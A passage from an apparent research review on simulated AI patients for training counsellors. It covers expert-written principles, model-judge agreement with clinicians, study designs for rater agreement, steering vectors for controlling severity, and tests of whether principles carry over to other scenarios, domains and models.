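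Models agree with experts more closely on specific criteria. The model judge that Bentley and colleagues tested reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three model judges on replies to users with psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so a model can have a good overall kappa and still judge one criterion badly. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found that raw agreement with experts also differed between tasks, at 89% for factual checks of hospital notes and 73% for counselling criteria.

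A fair test compares the model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares each of three physicians with the other two, using a fourth to settle disagreements, and then checks whether the model does about as well. On HealthBench, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a model judge scored 0.698 for matching physicians' marks, while the physicians themselves scored 0.672. The score is the average of F1 for criteria met and F1 for criteria not met.

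This test can't be run properly with five counsellors who agree as little as those in the Roleplay-doh study, because a poor judge might match them as well as they match one another. For now, it seems sensible to use models to check whether responses follow the principles and have people judge realism.

### One constitution, several, or a record of who wrote what

A single constitution suits the few rules that all patients share, and results from Bentley and colleagues suggest clinicians can apply specific shared standards consistently. But a compromise between seeking advice and refusing it may not describe any real client. Jafari and colleagues also warn that longer calibration can produce conformity instead of better judgement.

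Writing several constitutions works better when counsellors are thinking of different clients. PATIENT-Ψ has six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, prone to digress, and eager to please. Two psychologists decided which styles suited each client, and all 20 practitioners wanted to be able to choose between styles. But more constitutions won't help if two counsellors disagree about how the same client would behave.

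Jafari and colleagues recommend handling such disagreements by asking experts to state their clinical approach before they rate anything, then keeping the ratings separate by approach. A project could do the same for principles by recording who wrote each one, what kind of client it describes and where the writer works. A prison service could then choose principles from counsellors who had worked in prisons. The record wouldn't show who is right, and with only a few experts it couldn't show whether a difference came from an approach or from one person's habits. But it is worth keeping because it takes only a few minutes per patient.

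### A test in which everyone rates everyone

If every expert writes principles and rates everyone's AI patients, researchers can compare the improvement experts see in their own patients with the improvement they see in others'. To measure agreement, several experts must rate the same version of the same patient. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had two experts interview simulated patients based on 30 cases. For each case, one expert interviewed a version with a detailed profile and the other a version without it. The versions with detailed profiles got higher ratings, but the study couldn't measure agreement because only one expert interviewed each version.

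The procedure could be:

1. Each expert builds AI patients from remembered clients and writes a short summary of each client.
2. Someone else holds new conversations with the finished patients, both with and without principles.
3. Each expert rates unlabelled transcripts of both versions, for her own patients and for other people's.
4. Before rating others' patients, the expert reads the client summary for a random half of them.
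5. A few weeks later, she rates some of the same pairs again.

Let *g*ᵢⱼ be the gain that expert *j* sees in a patient created by expert *i*. A simple model is

*g*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + δ*o*ᵢⱼ + ε

Here μ is the average gain for other people's patients, *a*ᵢ accounts for some creators writing better principles, and *b*ⱼ accounts for some judges valuing principles more. *o*ᵢⱼ is 1 when experts rate their own patients and 0 otherwise, so δ is the extra gain for one's own patients, and ε is the residual. If everyone rates everyone, the *a* and *b* terms cancel because each expert counts equally as creator and judge in both averages. δ is then the average gain for own patients minus the average gain for others'.

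| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Experts often contradict their own earlier ratings | Noise |
| Agreement rises when experts have read the client summary | They were imagining different clients |
| Experts repeat their own ratings but still disagree after reading the summary | Different professional views |
| A large gain for one's own patients and almost none for others' | The principles capture one client or one expert's taste, or creators recognise their own rules |

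The last result needs a further check. A colleague could write principles for the same client from the summary, and the creator could say which of the two unlabeled versions she prefers and guess which is hers. If she prefers her own principles even when she guesses wrong, recognition can't explain her preference.

The number of experts needed depends mainly on how many of their own patients they rate. The standard error of δ is about σ√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of comparisons for own and others' patients, and σ is the standard deviation of a single gain. The significance level Louie and colleagues report for authenticity implies that σ was about 1.3 to 1.8 points. If σ is 1.5 and 24 experts each create three patients and rate those plus nine others, the study has 72 comparisons for own patients and 216 for others' patients, enough to detect a δ of about 0.6 in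 80% of studies.

In the Roleplay-doh study, the creators' average gain exceeded the judges' by only 0.22 on the statements that both groups rated. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 360 comparisons in which experts rate their own patients, which is more than most projects can collect. A study with 24 experts would still give a much better estimate of the gain for other people's patients, and it would show whether client summaries make experts agree more.

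## Checking whether principles work for other cases, domains and models

A list of principles that counsellors agree improved one AI patient may fail for another, or add nothing once the programme switches to a newer model. Depending on what has changed, people may be able to reuse the principles themselves, the procedure for eliciting them, or the step that checks each reply.

| What changes | Principles | Elicitation procedure | Checking step |
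|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario (another client) | Rules about manner may suit similar clients. Rules about one client's habits probably won't. | Yes | Yes |
| The domain (such as teaching instead of counselling) | Few, apart from general ones such as keeping replies short | Probably, with new worked examples | The method, but not prompts that mention patients and therapists |
| The model | The text carries over, but some rules may no longer be needed | Yes | Perhaps not needed, and it can spoil good replies |
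| The purpose (such as testing software instead of training people) | Only those that suit the new purpose | Yes, but the expert needs a new brief | Yes |

The rule that the lonely client mustn't accept suggestions straight away might also suit a student who is failing a course and hasn't told anyone. It would be wrong for many of the 12 clients whose creators wanted them to look actively for solutions, so a counsellor would have to say which kind of client the student is.

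Louie and colleagues caution readers about generalising from the principles, because they asked for challenging cases that would help to teach first-year counsellors, and this narrowed the range of clients. The lists are also incomplete. They cover only text chat, so nobody in the study had reason to write the rules about tone and pauses that a patient who speaks would need.

They are more optimistic about the tool, suggesting that it could work for teaching, coaching, conflict resolution and negotiation because none of its technical components is specific to mental health. That seems true of its steps but less true of its prompts. Someone building a simulated negotiator should replace the counselling example in the conversion prompts and the instruction in the checking prompt about showing emotions indirectly.

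### One list of principles for 100 patients

*Beyond Prompt* comes closest to testing principles on new scenarios. The researchers took 100 outpatient cases from a public collection of sample medical records and removed the diagnoses. They gave each patient, in turn, a problem with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social understanding. Each impairment had a single list of principles, which was used for all 100 patients. The memory list, for example, required the patient to forget instructions from one to three turns earlier and to express uncertainty instead of inventing an answer.

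The researchers compared these Roleplay-doh patients with four alternatives. Direct prompting gave the model a one-sentence description of the patient's impairment, such as a mild memory difficulty. PATIENT-Ψ gave it a model-written summary of how the impairment had affected the patient's beliefs and coping habits. Role Vectors and the researchers' own method, StsPatient, used steering vectors, which change a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Steering requires access to those numbers, so the researchers could use it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but not on GPT-5.

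People judged 100 dialogues for each method, half with a human therapist and half with GPT-5. They named up to two impairments they noticed in each, so one dialogue could count as both right and wrong. They also rated authenticity and training value on 5-point scales. The table averages the two halves.

| Model and method | Named the right impairment | Named a wrong one | Authenticity | Training value |
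|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct prompt | 64% | 41% | 3.28 | 3.41 |
| GPT-5, PATIENT-Ψ | 59% | 46% | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| GPT-5, Roleplay-doh | 69% | 37% | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct prompt | 56% | 54% | 3.04 | 3.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, PATIENT-Ψ | 62% | 52% | 3.60 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Roleplay-doh | 63% | 49% | 3.61 | 3.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, Role Vectors | 66% | 37% | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, StsPatient | 83% | 30% | 3.95 | 4.16 |

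Roleplay-doh scored higher than direct prompting on authenticity, by 0.5 points with GPT-5 and nearly 0.6 with Qwen3-8B, and on training value, by 0.4 with both. The gain therefore seems to hold across two very different models. Shorter replies are also less likely to explain the gain than in the original study, because the direct prompt already limited replies to three sentences.

But the direct prompt was a weak baseline. It named the impairment without describing how the patient should behave, and it had no checking step. PATIENT-Ψ, which used no elicited principles, did about as well as Roleplay-doh on authenticity and training value, so a fuller description might have produced much of the gain. The direct prompt also asked for a mild difficulty, while the researchers set StsPatient to produce a moderate one, which is easier to recognise.

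The principles didn't come from clinicians either. The authors write in the appendix that "we provided" the feedback, and they work in software, computing and data science. So the result is evidence about Roleplay-doh's procedure but not about what an expert adds to it.

The judges were five graduate students who volunteered from the authors' research group and their academic colleagues. They read about cognitive impairment beforehand and also played the human therapists, though nobody judged their own conversations. After scoring practice cases together, they agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 for authenticity and 0.75 for training value. They therefore applied the scales in similar ways, but a clinician who works with dementia might apply them quite differently.

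The averages also hide a large difference between impairments. For GPT-5, each figure here is out of 20 dialogues.

| Judges named the right impairment | Direct prompt | PATIENT-Ψ | Roleplay-doh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Attention | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| Processing speed | 11 | 6 | 18 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Social understanding | 11 | 18 | 7 |

Most of Roleplay-doh's advantage over direct prompting came from the processing speed impairment. Its principles for that impairment call for hesitation and false starts, which a patient can show in almost any reply. For social understanding, Roleplay-doh did worse than a one-sentence instruction, which the average alone would not show. It also did worse on Qwen3-8B (5 dialogues against 10). This may be because some of the social understanding principles apply only in certain situations. For example, a patient can miss the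 therapist's sarcasm only if the therapist is sarcastic, and questions about daily routines offer few opportunities for that. With 20 dialogues, the shortfall could also be due to chance.

### Controlling severity

A training programme may want the same patient at several levels of difficulty, and prompting seems to control difficulty poorly. In *Beyond Prompt*, an automated judge ranked three dialogues meant to show mild, moderate and severe impairment. On Qwen3-8B, the judge got the order right 41% of the time with direct prompting, 77% with Role Vectors and 94% with StsPatient, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

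To make a steering vector, the researchers had GPT-5 write about 1,000 pairs of examples for each impairment, one impaired and one healthy. They measured the model's activations on both halves of each pair and averaged the differences. Adding the resulting vector *v* to the activations *h* makes the model write more like the impaired examples. Role Vectors adds it at every token (a word or part of a word) and varies its strength, which can produce nonsense if the strength is too high. StsPatient keeps the strength fixed and varies how often it adds the vector:

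*h*′ = *h* + *zv*, where *z* is 1 with probability *s* and 0 otherwise

At *s* = 0.2, the vector affects about one token in five, so the patient lapses occasionally. At *s* = 0.9, the lapses are nearly constant.

The researchers did not report a severity score for Roleplay-doh, so the test shows that a word like "severe" is a poor way to control severity, but it does not show that principles are too. An expert could describe the patient's behaviour at each level. For example, a mildly impaired patient might lose one part of a three-part instruction, while a severely impaired patient might lose all of it.

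Better prompts might also narrow the gap. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks included choosing between a safe and a risky lottery and listing uses for a brick. Steering often did better than telling the model what kind of person to be, but its advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked the model to reason first.

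I would try a few example replies for each severity level before turning to steering, which requires an open model and someone who can modify how it runs. At the highest steering settings, the patient with impaired social understanding swore at the therapist and insulted him, and the researchers recommend a filter and lower settings for training. If a project uses steering, principles could still determine how the patient responds to the trainee while the vector controls how severe the impairment appears, though the researchers did not test that combination.

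### Lawyers, couples and students

Recent simulators for other professions also use expert knowledge, though often in forms other than a list of written rules. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, built WitnessSim so that junior lawyers could practise depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. They started with 14 expert-informed types of witness and removed those that behaved too much alike, leaving ten, including nervous, combative and overprepared. Each type is defined by six numbers between 0 and 1, for composure, knowledge, agreeableness, talkativeness, rigidity and how well prepared the witness seems. Each question changes these numbers according to its pressure, its topic and whether it is leading, and the updated numbers go into the model's prompt.

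This design makes reuse easier because it separates the witness's type from the facts, which come from the case file. A nervous witness can appear in a new case without anyone redefining nervousness. Lawyers who compared real and simulated testimony without knowing which was which showed no systematic preference for either. This is encouraging, although it doesn't prove the two were equally realistic. A counsellor's constitution could similarly list general rules for a guarded client separately from a particular client's habits.

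Simulating a couple poses a different problem, because the partners have to respond to each other as well as to the therapist. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026) used theory and expert knowledge to control when the couple raises problems, escalates and calms down. Therapists and other participants, who didn't know which version they were using, rated this simulation as more realistic and more useful for training than a baseline. The researchers suggest using the design for negotiation and mediation.

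Simulated students are harder in another way, because the model usually knows the answer. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that students created mainly by prompting can drift from novice to expert. The person teaching them may then stop explaining and accept their answers. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) is stricter, requiring that students simulated for teacher training keep some skills and reliably lack others.

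A principle such as "hesitate before answering" changes how a model playing a student talks, but doesn't remove its knowledge of fractions. A checking step for teaching should also test whether the reply uses a skill that the student isn't supposed to have. Mollick and colleagues' interview already collects the information needed for this check. However, their system currently varies the practice only within one encounter, and they leave practice across different cases to future work.

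### A different purpose

The same rules can also serve another purpose, for which a different kind of patient may be best. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played patients to test an AI interviewer. Their role sheets described traits, style of speech and patterns of resistance, and separated what the patient would share freely from what he would reveal only if he trusted the interviewer or was asked directly. These are effectively conditional principles, though people followed them instead of a model.

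A simulated patient used to test interviewers must treat them all alike. For each of 60 scenarios, one psychiatrist played the same patient for two versions of the interviewer, at least 48 hours apart, without knowing which was which. A patient who unexpectedly refuses to talk might teach a trainee a lot, but would mostly add noise to a comparison of interviewers. Principles written for training may therefore need revising before anyone uses them for testing.

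Anyone who reuses the principles should also ask permission from the people who wrote them, given the worries experts expressed in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. It is simplest to agree on later uses when the counsellor first signs up.

### Whether realistic patients teach anything

Most programmes build AI patients so that trainees will improve, but a realistic patient doesn't guarantee improvement. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* tested learning in a randomised study of 94 novices. Each novice chatted with one AI patient for ten minutes, practised with a second for 20 minutes and chatted with a third for ten. During the practice, only half could read a fine-tuned model's feedback on their messages.

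The simulated patients came from the Roleplay-doh study but ran on GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. The researchers chose three that third-party judges had rated at least 6 out of 7 for readiness as a training partner. Between 88 and 92 of the 94 novices found each patient authentic, with average ratings of 6.1 to 6.3 out of 7. The patients therefore seem to have stayed authentic after the change of model, at least to people with little counselling experience. But the researchers didn't test a version with only the scenario, so it's unclear whether the patients would have seemed as authentic without the principles.

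The researchers measured how the share of messages with certain features changed from the first chat to the last. Cohen's *d*, shown in brackets, is the change divided by its typical spread between people. A value of 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium effect.

| Share of the novice's messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
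| Strong reflections (restating what the client conveyed) | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Suggestions that need improvement | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

The last column is the most reliable because everyone met the three patients in the same order. The third patient was less open about her feelings, so some changes may reflect the patient rather than the practice. Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant. Reflections and questions improved significantly in the feedback group, but not significantly more than in the other group, so it is uncertain whether feedback caused the improvement.

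Even the empathy result should be read with some caution, because the researchers trained the automated scorers largely on the same expert-annotated conversations they had used to train the feedback model. Novices who copied the feedback's style would tend to score well, whether or not a real client would feel better understood. The study measured skills only immediately afterwards, with another AI patient, so it doesn't show whether the skills lasted or helped real clients.

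The trial tested feedback, not principles, but its results hint at which principles were missing. The patients resisted suggestions, and both groups made fewer poor suggestions. But the patients didn't respond differently when shown empathy, and novices who practised without feedback became less empathetic. The researchers think the patients' behaviour partly explains both changes.

If that is right, a constitution should specify how good counselling changes the client's behaviour, as well as what the client resists. One such principle could be "When the counsellor accurately describes how you feel, share one detail you had been holding back." One participant found a patient's refusals unconvincing because most real people would eventually agree "just to get you to shut up". A rule telling the patient to sometimes agree insincerely might be more realistic and would also teach novices to distrust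 quick agreement.

A direct test of whether principles improve learning would probably have to be larger. The researchers calculated that 94 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.4. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many, or 376. Smaller projects could at least use scripted messages, without trainees, to check whether the patient reacts differently to good and bad counselling.

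### A procedure for reuse

Nobody can tell from reading a list which principles will still work elsewhere. A modest test would go like this:

1. Before eliciting anything, set aside some scenarios that the expert won't see while writing principles. Include clients similar to the original and a few who differ in an important way, such as wanting advice.
2. Ask the expert to mark each finished principle as specific to this client, typical of a kind of client, or suitable for nearly everyone. Remove the client-specific ones before reuse.
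3. On each held-out scenario, compare the scenario-only prompt, the reused principles and, if there is time, principles that the expert writes for that scenario.
4. Whenever the model changes, run the scenario-only prompt again before judging the principles. Also try the new model with and without the checking step.
5. Remove one principle at a time and regenerate replies to the trainee messages used for testing the checking step, several times each because replies vary.
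6. For a new domain or purpose, decide what the simulated person is for and measure that separately from realism.

Step 3 gives a simple measure of how much carries over:

share of the gain kept = (reused − scenario only) / (newly written − scenario only)

Suppose counsellors rate the scenario-only patient 4.8, the patient with reused principles 5.1 and the one with new principles 5.4. Reuse then achieves half the gain from new principles (0.3/0.6) and takes almost none of the expert's time, which may be a worthwhile trade-off. The fraction becomes meaningless when new principles barely help, so it helps to report the three ratings as well.

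Step 4 is there to avoid crediting the principles with what a new model does without them. Suppose principles raised an old model's score from 4.8 to 5.4, and a new model scores 5.6 with the same list. If the new model scores 5.5 from the scenario alone, the principles add only 0.1, and the programme may not need to collect more of them.

For five principles, step 5 needs seven versions: the full list, five lists with one principle missing, and the scenario alone. Ratings on a 7-point scale are probably too coarse to detect the effect of a single rule, so it is better to count the behaviour it governs, such as how often the client accepts the first suggestion. If two rules overlap, removing either one may change nothing because the other still produces the same behaviour. It is therefore worth testing the list without both rules before deleting them, to see whether the client starts agreeing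 to ring his mother.
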